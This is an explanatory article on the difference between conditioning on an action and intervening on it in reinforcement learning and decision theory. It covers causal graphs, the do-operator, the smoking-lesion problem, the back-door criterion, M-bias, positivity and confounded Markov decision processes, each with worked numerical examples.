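# When seeing an agent's action and intervening on it give the same value

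## What is the difference between seeing an action and doing it?

The value of an action is the outcome one should expect from it. One can calculate it in two ways, which do not always give the same number. Conditioning on the action means averaging what happened in the cases where somebody took it. Intervening on the action means supposing that someone sets it from outside, regardless of what would normally have led to it, and working out what would follow.

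Seeing an action and doing it can give very different probabilities for the same result. People who have just seen a doctor are ill far more often than people who have not, so a visit is evidence of illness. But sending someone to the doctor does not make them ill, and keeping a sick person away does not cure them. Schulte and Poupart (2024) use this old example in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* to remind people who build learning programs that an action can be correlated with a result without causing it.

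In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best, the difference between seeing and doing an action determines how far the program can trust records of what others did. In philosophy, the same difference separates two theories of rational choice, evidential and causal decision theory, whose followers can agree on every fact of a case and still choose opposite acts.

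### Causal graphs and the do-operator

In an invented example, a lesion, which is a small abnormality in the body, makes people crave cigarettes and sometimes also gives them cancer, while smoking does no harm. A causal graph represents this example with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Here, arrows run from the lesion to the craving, from the craving to smoking, and from the lesion to cancer, but none runs from smoking to cancer.

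The graph also fixes how the probabilities fit together. Each variable has a probability that depends only on its direct causes, and multiplying these gives the probability of any complete case (the bar reads "given"):

P(lesion, craving, smoking, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(craving | lesion) × P(smoking | craving) × P(cancer | lesion)

A confounder is a common cause of the action and the outcome that the learner does not condition on. The lesion is a confounder for a learner who sees only who smokes and who falls ill. For a learner who has a scan of every patient and uses it, the lesion is still a common cause but not a confounder. Whether a common cause is a confounder therefore depends on the learner. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates this with a physician who prescribes without access to the patient's DNA, while other physicians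 have the DNA results and use them to choose the drug.

Now suppose that somebody sets the smoking from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(smoke), and the operation is a deletion: one removes every arrow that points into the action and leaves the rest of the graph alone. The lesion still produces the craving and still causes cancer, but the craving no longer affects who smokes. In the formula, the factor for smoking drops out:

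P(lesion, craving, cancer | do(smoke)) = P(lesion) × P(craving | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define the operator as the product of all the factors except the one for the variable being set. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) gives an equivalent description using equations. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes, and an intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.

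An intervention in this sense must directly affect only the action, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, ask whether one could test the effect of feeling wealthy on happiness by giving someone a large sum of money that the person knows is stolen. This would be a clean intervention on wealth for someone who does not care where money comes from, but not for most people, because the theft affects their happiness directly. Recognising a clean intervention therefore requires already knowing some cause and effect, and Heckerman and Shachter take this as a reason to base the notion of cause on something more basic. Similarly, do(smoke) stands for an ideal setting of one variable, while a real way of making people smoke, such as threatening them, may directly affect other variables too.

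### The two values of a single choice

The symbol x stands for whatever the learner knows before the choice, a for the action, and Y for the outcome, expressed as a number. The observational value of the action, E[Y | x, a], is the average outcome among people in situation x who happened to take a. The interventional value, E[Y | x, do(a)], is the average outcome that would result if everyone in situation x were made to take a.

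Both values split up over the hidden causes, which u stands for here:

E[Y | x, a] = Σ_u P(u | x, a) × E[Y | x, a, u]

E[Y | x, do(a)] = Σ_u P(u | x) × E[Y | x, a, u]

The last factor is the same in both lines. If u contains every common cause of the action and the outcome, then once u is known, it makes no difference to the outcome whether the action was observed or brought about. Only the weights differ. Seeing a patient smoke raises the weight on the lesion because it is evidence about the patient's body, while making a patient smoke provides no such evidence and leaves the weight unchanged. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) traces the bias in learning from historical records to the same source, which is that the people who received an action in the past are not a representative sample of the hidden cause.

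The error can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, A and B, where recovery depends on the treatment and on the patient's age, rescaled so that patients are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give A to the oldest fifth of the patients and B to everyone else. Patients on A recover if their rescaled age is below 0.4. The cutoff for B is slightly lower, taken here as 0.3 for illustration. B is therefore worse for patients between 0.3 and 0.4, and the two treatments give the same result for everyone else.

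Now suppose privacy rules remove the ages from the records. The youngest 80% of patients took B, and the youngest 30% recovered, so the observational value of B is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The observational value of A is 0, because everyone who took it was too old for either drug to help. But 40% of patients would recover if the clinic gave everybody A, and 30% if it gave everybody B. A learner who ranks the drugs by these records alone therefore picks B, the worse drug, and more records of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in that choice.

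### Policies, records and sequences

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy that produced a set of data is called the behaviour policy, or the logging policy when somebody recorded its choices. In the clinic, it is the physicians' habit of sorting patients by age. An intervention can replace the whole behaviour policy with another, as when a hospital tells its staff to prescribe by a new rule. The simplest such intervention sets one action to a constant.

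In online learning, an agent acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In offline learning, it has only a fixed set of records, often of someone else's behaviour. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a sport like hockey, where a player who learns from her own shots knows whether she was injured when she took them, but a coach who learns from match data may not.

They assume that half of all players and, independently, half of all goalkeepers are healthy. A player close to the goal shoots exactly when healthy, and a shot from there goes in exactly when the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. The coach sees positions, shots and goals. Half of the shots the coach sees from close to the goal go in, because only healthy players shoot and half of all goalkeepers are unhealthy. If the coach instead orders a player close to the goal to shoot, the chance of a goal is one in four, because the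 player has only a one in two chance of being healthy.

Most learning problems involve many choices in a row. Call everything up to the current choice, all observations and all actions, the history h. The standard measure of an action in a sequence is its Q-value: the total reward to expect from taking action a after history h and following some policy π from then on. Like the value of a single choice, it has an observational and an interventional version. With R for the immediate reward, o for the next observation and γ for a discount factor, a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards, the observational version is

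Q(h, a) = E[R | h, a] + γ Σ_o P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

where V(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) × Q(h, a) is the value of being in a situation and following π. An equation of this form, which computes the value of now from the value of next, is a Bellman equation. For the interventional version one writes do(a) in the two places where the observational equation conditions on a:

Q_do(h, a) = E[R | h, do(a)] + γ Σ_o P(o | h, do(a)) × V_do(h, a, o)

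A hidden cause can therefore bias both the reward estimate and the prediction of the next state at every step, and the recursion carries both errors back to earlier choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the equation for evaluating a policy must use interventional quantities where such hidden causes exist, because observational quantities give only a naive estimate of the value.

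In the hockey model, suppose that a player close to the goal shoots half the time, whatever the player's health, and otherwise passes, which keeps possession with probability one half. Schulte and Poupart treat the position after a successful pass as the same position. With the observational numbers, the position is worth V = ½ × ½ + ¼V, or 1/3 of a goal. With the interventional numbers, it is worth V = ½ × ¼ + ¼V, or 1/6 of a goal, so the observational value of the whole attack is twice the interventional value, as it is for a single shot.

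When an agent makes a sequence of choices rather than a single one, we must also decide how to treat its past actions. Everitt and colleagues intervene only on the next action. Even for an agent that reasons causally, they keep earlier actions in the history as ordinary evidence about the hidden state. This is right if the hidden state influenced those actions. If an experimenter had forced them, they would not be evidence about that state, and each would need its own do-operator.

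### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theorists traditionally evaluate options with a table of acts and possible states of the world. For each act, they average the values of the outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds the condition that the states must be independent of the acts. The lesion meets this condition in one sense, because smoking does not cause it, but fails it in another, because smokers have the lesion more often than other people do.

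Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should choose by the observational value. The agent supposes that it takes an act, updates all its beliefs on that supposition, including those about hidden causes, and picks the act with the best expected outcome. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Arif Ahmed have defended versions of it. Its appeal is that it treats one's own act like any other piece of information. As Everitt and colleagues present the evidentialist's argument, if an act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, then performing it is evidence about which state obtains, even though the act does not cause that state.

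Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose by the interventional value. In this theory, the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the act only through its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this dependence as causal rather than merely evidential. Philosophers have formulated the theory in several ways, some without causal graphs, and the version with the do-operator matches the learning literature. The usual argument for the theory is that an act under my control should not change my opinion about things it cannot affect, such as whether I have the lesion, which is already settled when I reach for the packet.

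Everitt and colleagues show that the formulas their evidential and causal agents use to predict the next observation differ only in the agents' beliefs about the hidden state. After the same history, the evidential agent uses the probability of that state given the history and its next action, while the causal agent uses the probability given the history alone. This is the same difference in weights as in the single choice.

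### The smoking lesion in numbers

The example of the invented disease is what philosophers call a medical Newcomb problem: a choice in which a bodily condition causes both a tendency to act and a bad outcome, while the act itself is harmless. (The name comes from Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about a predictor and two boxes.) Real smoking does cause cancer, which makes the example awkward, so Everitt and colleagues prefer a story about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The smoking version is better known, and it works as long as readers remember that the lesion causes all the harm in this story.

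Let the lesion have probability 0.2. A person feels the craving with probability 0.9 if they have the lesion and 0.1 if they don't. They smoke with probability 0.8 if they feel the craving and 0.1 if they don't. The probability of cancer is 0.5 with the lesion and 0.05 without it. Smoking is worth +1 to the agent and cancer −10.

In an imagined group of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. Of these, 180 feel the craving, and 144 of them smoke. The other 20 do not feel it, and 2 of them smoke, making 146 smokers with the lesion. Of the 800 people without the lesion, 80 feel the craving, and 64 of them smoke. The other 720 do not feel it, and 72 of them smoke, making 136 smokers without the lesion. In total, 282 people smoke and 718 do not.

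Of the 282 smokers, 146 have the lesion, a share of 0.518, compared with 0.2 in the whole population. The smokers' chance of cancer is therefore 0.518 × 0.5 + 0.482 × 0.05 = 0.283. Of the 718 abstainers, only 54 have the lesion, a share of 0.075, so their chance of cancer is 0.075 × 0.5 + 0.925 × 0.05 = 0.084. An observer who didn't know about the lesion would see smokers get cancer more than three times as often as abstainers.

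An intervention sets the act from outside. If all 1,000 people are made to smoke, 200 of them still have the lesion, and the expected number of cancers is 200 × 0.5 + 800 × 0.05 = 140. If all 1,000 are made to abstain, the expected number is also 140. The chance of cancer is 0.14 under either intervention, because neither changes who has the lesion.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the lesion, on seeing the act | 0.518 | 0.075 |
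| Chance of cancer, on seeing the act | 0.283 | 0.084 |
| Observational value | −1.83 | −0.84 |
| Chance of the lesion, on setting the act | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of cancer, on setting the act | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Interventional value | −0.40 | −1.40 |

The observational value of smoking is 1 − 10 × 0.283 = −1.83 and that of abstaining is −10 × 0.084 = −0.84, so an agent who chooses by observational value abstains. The interventional values are 1 − 10 × 0.14 = −0.40 for smoking and −1.40 for abstaining, so an agent who chooses by interventional value smokes. In both cases the preferred act wins by about 1, which is as much as the pleasure of smoking is worth. Conditioning undervalues smoking by 1.43 and overvalues abstaining by 0.56.

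For the causal agent, smoking is better by exactly 1, however bad cancer is. The evidential agent weighs that 1 against a difference of 0.199 in the chance of cancer, so it abstains once cancer is more than about five times as bad as smoking is good. If cancer were milder than that, both agents would smoke, but they would still expect different payoffs.

The reversal also occurs with other probabilities. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, half of all people carry the parasite. Carriers pet a kitten with probability 0.8, and others with probability 0.2. The payoffs are the same, +1 for petting and −10 for the illness. The observational value is −7 for petting and −2 for leaving the kitten alone, while the interventional values are −4 and −5 respectively. Everitt and colleagues regard petting as the right choice because it yields more utility, and they treat the example as evidence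 against evidential decision theory.

The smoking case relies heavily on the assumption that the evidential agent conditions only on its own act, and not even on its craving. Defenders of the evidential agent reply that an agent who already notices the desire to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. The reference entry *Evidential Decision Theory* calls this reply the tickle defence. Without such knowledge, the chance of the lesion rises from 0.2 to 0.518 for an agent who sees the act of smoking, but stays at 0.2 for an agent who sets it.

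## Which causes of the action must be known?

A learner can get the right value for an action without knowing much of what affects the outcome, but it needs to know whatever directly affects the action. In the smoking example, the lesion causes the cancer, but only the craving directly influences who smokes. A learner who conditions on the craving therefore gets the same value for smoking whether people chose to smoke or were made to.

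### Why the direct causes are enough

A variable's parents are its direct causes in a causal graph. Pearl shows in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) that once the action and the values of its parents are known, it makes no difference to the rest of the graph whether the action arose normally or by intervention.

The proof takes three lines. Let pa stand for the values of the parents, a for the action, and s for the values of all the other variables, including the outcome. As before, the intervention removes the factor P(a | pa) from the probability of a complete case, P(s, pa, a), which amounts to dividing by it:

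P(s, pa | do(a)) = P(s, pa, a) / P(a | pa)

Summing both sides over s gives the probability of the parents' values under the intervention. The parents have the same values in every term of this sum, so P(a | pa) is a constant and comes out in front:

P(pa | do(a)) = P(pa, a) / P(a | pa)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(a | pa):

P(s | pa, do(a)) = P(s, pa, a) / P(pa, a) = P(s | pa, a)

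Since s includes the outcome, E[Y | pa, do(a)] = E[Y | pa, a]. The equation still holds if a learner who knows other variables in s conditions both sides on them too. Schulte and Poupart state the result for any set of known variables that contains all the parents.

The cancellation fails for a learner who doesn't know the parents, because the learner must also sum over their possible values, and P(a | pa) varies with them. It is 0.8 for people who crave cigarettes and 0.1 for everyone else, so cravers are heavily overrepresented among smokers.

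Pearl also explains the result without algebra. He adds a node to the graph for an outside force that either stays idle or sets the action, with a single arrow from this node to the action. If we don't know whether a smoker has the craving, we learn something about their health from hearing that nobody forced them to smoke, because an unforced smoker probably has the craving. Hearing this adds nothing to what we know about their health once we know whether they have the craving.

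The proof assumes that the graph leaves out nothing important. Only 80% of the people with the craving smoke, so something else must determine which of them do. If that factor is like a private coin toss and affects nothing else, the learner needs to know only the craving. If it is stress, and stress also causes cancer, then stress is a second direct cause of smoking, and the learner has to know it too. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) requires any factor judged to influence two or more variables to appear in the graph as a separate variable.

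### The smoking example with the craving known

Of the 1,000 people in the smoking example, 260 feel the craving. Of these, 208 smoke and 52 abstain. The lesion is present in 144 of the smokers and 36 of the abstainers. The share with the lesion is 0.692 in both groups, so the chance of cancer is also the same, at 0.692 × 0.5 + 0.308 × 0.05 = 0.362.

The other 740 people do not feel the craving. Among them, 2 of the 74 smokers and 18 of the 666 abstainers have the lesion, a share of 0.027 each time, and the chance of cancer is 0.062. With smoking worth +1 and cancer −10 as before, the values are:

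| | Chance of cancer, smoking or not | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 0.362 | −2.62 | −3.62 |
| No craving | 0.062 | 0.38 | −0.62 |

These are both the observational and the interventional values. In each row, smoking is worth exactly 1 more than not smoking, so an agent who conditions on its craving smokes under either decision theory. Learning of the craving raises the probability of cancer almost sixfold, but smoking then gives no further evidence of cancer.

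### The back-door criterion

Suppose now that the learner has a scan showing who has the lesion but knows nothing about cravings. The lesion is not a direct cause of smoking, but seeing and doing agree again because the chance of cancer is 0.5 with the lesion and 0.05 without it, whether or not the person smokes. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) shows more generally that conditioning on all the direct causes of the outcome also makes seeing and doing interchangeable. Knowing the action's direct causes is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

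Pearl's back-door criterion covers all these cases. A path is any series of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from the action to the outcome is one that begins with an arrow into the action. The smoking example has one:

smoking ← craving ← lesion → cancer

Such a path can make the action and the outcome correlate even if neither affects the other. Conditioning on a variable on the path normally blocks the path, as conditioning on either the craving or the lesion does here. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A collider already blocks the path, and conditioning on it or on one of its effects removes the block.

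A set of variables z satisfies the criterion if none of them is an effect of the action, even indirectly, and if together they block every back-door path. Seeing and doing then agree within each value of z, and the interventional value for the whole population is an average over those values:

E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_z P(z) × E[Y | a, z]

When the cause is the craving, this gives a chance of cancer of 0.26 × 0.362 + 0.74 × 0.062 = 0.14, the same as we found earlier by making everybody smoke. Weighting by the share of cravers among smokers, 208 out of 282, instead gives the observational figure of 0.283.

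The parents of the action always pass this test. Every back-door path goes first from the action to one of its parents. The arrow points away from the parent, so the parent cannot be a collider on that path, and knowing its value blocks the path. A smaller set is often enough. If the price of cigarettes also influences who smokes, it is a second parent, but it is connected with cancer only through smoking, so a learner who knows the craving can ignore the price. Pearl points out that an analyst can therefore choose the variables that cost least to measure.

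The criterion is closely related to the second rule of the do-calculus, Pearl's set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. For a single action, and with x for whatever the learner knows, the second rule is:

P(y | x, do(a)) = P(y | x, a), if x blocks every path between the action and the outcome in the graph without the arrows that leave the action

Deleting the arrows that leave the action removes the paths through which it has effects, so the only paths left from the action are back-door paths. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, therefore restate the rule as requiring that no back-door path be open given what is known. The full rule also allows for other actions being held fixed, which matters when actions follow one another.

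When the condition fails, the two values can still coincide by luck. For example, a second hidden cause might make people smoke and also protect them against cancer exactly as much as the lesion harms them. But the graph alone doesn't guarantee such a coincidence. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) proves that the conditions of the do-calculus are necessary for its equalities to hold in every model with a given graph.

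### A variable that opens a path

Conditioning on everything a learner can measure before the action can create a gap between seeing the action and intervening on it where there was none. Suppose a population of 400 people has 100 for each combination of rich or not rich and talented or not talented. A college admits the 300 who are rich or talented. Eighty percent of the rich play golf, and 20% of the others do. All 400 people later sit an exam, which the talented pass and the rest fail. Golf has no effect on the result.

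In the whole population, half of the golfers and half of the non-golfers pass, and half of the population would pass if everyone had to play or if nobody could play. Among those admitted, however, 100 of the 180 golfers pass (0.56) and 100 of the 120 non-golfers pass (0.83), so golf looks harmful. Yet if all 300 had to play, 200 would pass (0.67), and the same 200 would pass if none of them could play.

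The reason is that an admitted person who is not rich must be talented. Golf is evidence of wealth, and among the admitted, wealth is evidence against talent. The path runs

golf ← wealth → admission ← talent → exam

with admission as a collider. A learner who ignores admission leaves this path blocked, and one who conditions on admission alone opens it. A learner who conditions on admission and wealth closes it again, as the result about parents guarantees, since wealth is the only parent of playing golf.

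Statisticians call this M-bias, after the shape of the graph. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a study of whether preterm delivery affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes, which includes only mothers without diabetes. A mother's social and economic position may influence both preterm delivery and her own diabetes, and her genes may influence both her diabetes and her child's. If so, restricting the study to non-diabetic mothers makes these two hidden causes statistically dependent.

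Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014) contrasts the advice of the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum with Pearl's warning that adjusting for a collider can introduce bias even if the variable precedes the treatment. It also cites earlier analyses and simulations in which the bias was small in many realistic settings. In the linear version in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the bias is proportional to the product of the strengths of the four links. It should therefore be small when the links are weak, since four links of strength 0.3 multiply to less than 0.01. The links in the golf example are much stronger.

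The choice is harder when the collider is also a common cause. If admission encouraged people to play golf and also helped them with the exam, ignoring it would leave one back-door path open, and conditioning on it alone would open another. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this butterfly bias and says it is unclear which error is worse, though it repeats the advice to err on the side of adjusting. One of Pearl's diagrams has the same structure, and measuring a second variable solves the problem there. In the golf case, conditioning on admission and either wealth or talent blocks both paths.

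### An effect of the action

The back-door criterion rules out conditioning on effects of the action, but the second rule of the do-calculus does not. In *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, Pearl (2015) explains how both can be right, using a graph in which education affects skill and skill alone determines salary.

Suppose 80% of people who go to college become highly skilled, compared with 20% of those who don't. The highly skilled earn 40,000 a year and everyone else earns 20,000, whether or not they went to college. Nothing confounds the choice. A school-leaver deciding whether to go can expect 0.8 × 40,000 + 0.2 × 20,000 = 36,000 with college and 24,000 without it. Given high skill, however, the observational and interventional values of college are both 40,000, and so is the value of staying at home, so college appears to make no difference.

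To find the interventional value given high skill, we suppose that everybody goes to college and look at what the people who end up highly skilled earn. We then suppose that everybody stays at home and look at what the highly skilled earn in that case, though they are a different set of people. This is an odd comparison, and Pearl says he has never seen anyone pose it as a research question in its own right. A chooser wants to know what will happen to one person under each option, and the choice will affect that person's skill.

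Averaging over skill with the back-door formula does not help. If half the population goes to college, half is highly skilled, and the formula gives 30,000 for both options. The formula weights each skill level by how common it is now, but going to college changes how likely each level is. So x should include only variables whose values the action cannot change.

### Actions that nobody takes

Even a learner who knows every parent of the action needs some cases to learn from. In the hockey model, an injured player never shoots, so the observational value of a shot by an injured player is an average over zero shots, which is undefined. Positivity is the requirement that every action to be valued has a non-zero chance of being taken in the situation considered.

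The proof relied on positivity when it divided by P(a | pa). Shpitser and Pearl require this probability to be above zero before they treat the effect of an action as well defined. Someone with the whole hockey model, but not someone with only the records, can still work out that an injured player who shoots on the coach's orders will not score, because the model specifies what happens to shots that nobody takes.

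Positivity often fails where the learner knows most about how people chose. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example puts the patients' ages back into its records, so the learner knows the only parent of the action. The patients who would do better on drug A, those between 0.3 and 0.4 on the age scale, still never received it. The records no longer mislead the learner about A at those ages, but they contain no data on it either. When a strict rule picks the action from known facts alone, each situation has only one action, so comparing actions requires some variation that the known facts do not explain.

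Sometimes conditioning on a different set of variables solves the problem. If everyone with the craving smoked and nobody else did, conditioning on the craving would leave no abstainers to compare with the smokers. Conditioning on the lesion would still work, because 180 of the 200 people with the lesion would smoke and 20 would not, and both groups would have the same chance of cancer. No alternative set works in the clinic example, because age affects recovery directly and no other variable lies between age and the prescription.

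### Equal probabilities, equal values and equal rankings

The result about parents establishes that the outcome has the same probability distribution under seeing and doing, which is stronger than having the same expected value. Suppose a hidden trait makes half of all people gamblers, and only gamblers take a certain action. The action yields 0 or 10 with equal chances for a gambler, and would yield exactly 5 for anyone else. The average is 5 whether one observes the people who take the action or makes everyone take it. But the chance of getting 10 is one half in the first case and one quarter in the second, which matters to anyone who needs at least 8.

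Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, uses bets to compare beliefs after seeing and after doing. An analyst, Alex, bets a dollar on whether Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year. Alex may bet one way after observing that Mr Kane chose to earn a degree, and the other way after forcing him to get one. If Alex bets the same way both times, this shows only that both probabilities lie on the same side of one half. To conclude that the probabilities are equal, we would need Alex to rank every possible bet the same way in both cases.

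A learner who only has to pick the best action needs even less, because the two values only have to rank the same action first. In the hockey model, the coach's records put the value of a shot from close to the goal at 1/2 instead of the correct 1/4. But if only the immediate chance of a goal counts, not shooting is worth 0 under both values, so both still rank shooting first.

Only the difference between two actions' errors affects their ranking. In the smoking example without the craving, the two errors add up to 1.99 against smoking, more than its true lead of 1, so the order reverses. In the hockey case, the error favours the action that is already better, so the order stays the same.

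That agreement holds only while the options stay the same. Suppose the hockey team also has a rehearsed move that scores 1/3 of the time, whoever is healthy. In the records, shots score 1/2 of the time, so shooting still looks better than the move. But when a coach orders players to shoot, they score only 1/4 of the time, so the coach would do better to order the move.

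## Is it enough to see the whole state?

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that the learner sees the state of its environment, meaning everything about the current situation that bears on what happens next. Whether this rules out confounding between an action and its outcome depends on what "everything" covers, because the agent whose actions the learner studies may have reacted to something that was not recorded.

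### States and observations

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward whose expected value depends on s and a. It has the Markov property, which means that given the current state and action, earlier ones provide no further information about what comes next. In Schulte and Poupart's hockey model, a state specifies whether the player is close to the goal, whether the player is healthy and whether the goalkeeper is healthy, so there are eight states.

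A partially observable Markov decision process has the same parts as a Markov decision process, but the agent sees only some of the state. A hockey player knows their own position and health but not the goalkeeper's health. The agent's current observation usually lacks the Markov property, because earlier observations can give information about the hidden part. In the hockey model, a goalkeeper who stops a close shot from a healthy player must be healthy, so remembering the save is useful. The agent can condition on its whole history or condense it into a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible value of the hidden part.

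### When the state contains every cause of the choice

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses an action using only the state s, which the learner sees in full, and a random source, such as a die, that is unrelated to the hidden noise u affecting the next state. As with a single choice, the observational transition probability weights the values of u by P(u | s, a), and the interventional one weights them by P(u | s). Once s is known, the action gives no further information about u, so the two weights are equal. Observing an action and intervening on it therefore give the same transition probabilities, and the same argument applies to the expected reward. The Bellman equation computes Q-values from these two quantities and the policy under evaluation, so the Q-values agree as well.

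This is the result about an action's direct causes, applied to the case where the state is the only direct cause apart from the die. However random the environment is, seeing the action and intervening on it still give the same value if the noise in the outcome has no connection with the action.

Schulte and Poupart cite AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that its developers first trained on a fixed set of games between masters. Go has no hidden information, so the program had access to the same board as the players whose moves it learned from. Schulte and Poupart therefore count this as a case where a learner can safely use records of other agents' behaviour.

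The example needs a qualification, because a board position describes the game but not the players. Suppose that two moves in a position are equally good. Half of the players in the records are strong and win from that position 70% of the time, while the weak ones win 30% of the time. Strong players choose the first move 80% of the time and weak players 20% of the time. In the records, the first move then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of games and the second wins 38%, although either move would win half of the games if everyone had to play it. This bias arises when the learner takes the final result as the outcome, because the player's skill affects both the move and the result. It can't affect predictions of the position right after a move, which the rules determine.

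### Hidden noise in a fully recorded process

Zhang and Bareinboim (2016), in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a process in which the learner records every state, action and reward and still gets the values wrong. At each step there is a hidden variable u, and three equations determine what happens:

a = f(s, u)

r = g(s, a, u)

s′ = h(s, a, u)

Here r is the reward and f is the behaviour policy. The hidden variable can affect the choice, the reward and the next state at once. Researchers now call this a confounded Markov decision process. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses equations of the same form for data from a demonstrator whom the learner only watches.

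Zhang and Bareinboim's main example is a physician who sees the same patients regularly. At each visit she measures whether a patient's corticosteroid level is low or high, decides whether to give a drug, and then records whether the patient is healthy. The patient's mood (positive or negative) and financial situation (wealthy or poor) also affect her decision and the patient's health, but she does not record them. The four combinations of mood and finances are equally common.

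When the level is low, she gives the drug to patients who have exactly one of the two disadvantages, a negative mood or poverty. When the level is high, she gives it to those who have both or neither. In all eight situations, this turns out to be the worse of her two options. Among patients with a low level who got no drug, for example, the chance of good health is 0.2 for those with neither disadvantage and 0.3 for those with both, so the records show an average of 0.25. If she gave the drug to nobody, the other patients with a low level would go without it too, and their chances are 0.9 and 0.8. The average over all four groups is 0.55. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

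| Corticosteroid level | Chance of good health, on seeing the decision | Chance of good health, on setting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low, with or without the drug | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| High, with or without the drug | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The reward estimated from the records is 0.3 too low at every visit. With Zhang and Bareinboim's discount factor of 0.99, the error adds up to 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 30 over an unlimited number of visits. The best rule that uses only the corticosteroid level is to give the drug when the level is high and withhold it when the level is low, because this makes a low level more likely at the next visit. This rule is worth about 54, but its value estimated from the records would be about 24.

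The error is the same for both options and both levels, so it does not affect the ranking, and a learner who used the records would still find this rule. But this depends on the numbers used here. Zhang and Bareinboim report another version of the model in which the observational values favour the wrong action.

They also ran standard learning algorithms on the physician's problem. The algorithms experimented with the drug themselves, but did about as well as choosing at random. This is because, as the table shows, the two options are equally good for the patient's immediate health at either level, so a learner that sees only the level can gain only by making a low level more frequent. By my calculation from their probabilities, this raises the average chance of good health from 0.52 to 0.54. A physician who paid attention to mood and finances and did the opposite of what this one does would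 raise the chance to 0.85 at a low level and 0.75 at a high one.

In a second example, about job training, the hidden variables affect the next state instead of the reward. A training centre accepts or rejects applicants based on their salary, health and family finances, but records only their salary band. If the four combinations of health and finances are equally common, then in the records, applicants in one of the two bands have a 0.3 chance of being in that band next time, whether the centre accepted or rejected them. If the centre accepted everybody or rejected everybody, the chance would be 0.525.

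Checking that the recorded states have the Markov property would not reveal any of this. Bareinboim and colleagues show that in a confounded process, observational and interventional probabilities can differ even though the past is irrelevant to the future given the current state. This is because the hidden variable takes a new value at each step, independently of its old values, so earlier states contain no information about it that could help predict later ones. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) calls hidden confounders of this kind memoryless.

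A patient's mood may change between visits in this way, but poverty usually lasts. If the patients' finances stayed the same between visits, earlier records would provide information about those finances, and the current corticosteroid level would no longer summarise the past.

Whether the learner in these examples saw the whole state depends on what "state" means. Schulte and Poupart treat a confounded process as a kind of partially observable one, in which mood and finances are the unseen part of the state, so seeing the whole state is enough. Zhang and Bareinboim use the word only for the recorded variable with the Markov property, and seeing all of that is not enough. The difference is in terminology, not mathematics, but someone who has checked only that a data set contains a state in Zhang and Bareinboim's sense may wrongly assume that it contains one in Schulte and Poupart's.

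### A hidden state that did not influence the choice

Partial observability does not by itself cause confounding, a point Zhang and Bareinboim make about partially observable processes in general.

Suppose half of 1,000 patients have an infection that nobody can observe directly. A test is positive for 80% of the infected and 20% of the others. The doctor gives a drug to 80% of those who test positive and 20% of those who test negative, choosing at random within each group. Without the drug, 20% of the infected and 80% of the others recover. The drug raises both recovery rates by ten percentage points.

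Of the 500 patients with a positive test, 400 are infected. The lot does not depend on the infection, so 80% are infected both among the 400 who get the drug and among the 100 who do not. The recovery rates are 0.42 with the drug and 0.32 without it. If the doctor treated all 500, the rate would also be 0.42, and if the doctor treated none, it would be 0.32. For a negative test, the corresponding rates are 0.78 and 0.68. A learner who knows the test result therefore gets the right values without knowing who is infected.

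A learner who ignores the test gets a different answer. Of the 500 patients who received the drug, 340 are infected, compared with 160 of the 500 who did not. The recovery rates are 0.49 with the drug and 0.61 without it, so the drug looks harmful, even though recovery would be 0.6 if everyone received it and 0.5 if no one did. The doctor chose based on the test, which is part of the history. Conditioning only on what one sees at the moment of choice can therefore introduce a bias that conditioning on the whole history would avoid.

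*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* distinguishes two problems that hidden states cause when choosing a policy. If the behaviour policy depended on a hidden variable, the records give biased estimates of the transition probabilities. Even a learner who knew the true probabilities would face a partially observable process, for which finding the best policy is generally intractable. When the hidden variable is memoryless, this second problem becomes manageable, because finding the best policy based on the recorded state reduces to solving an ordinary Markov decision process.

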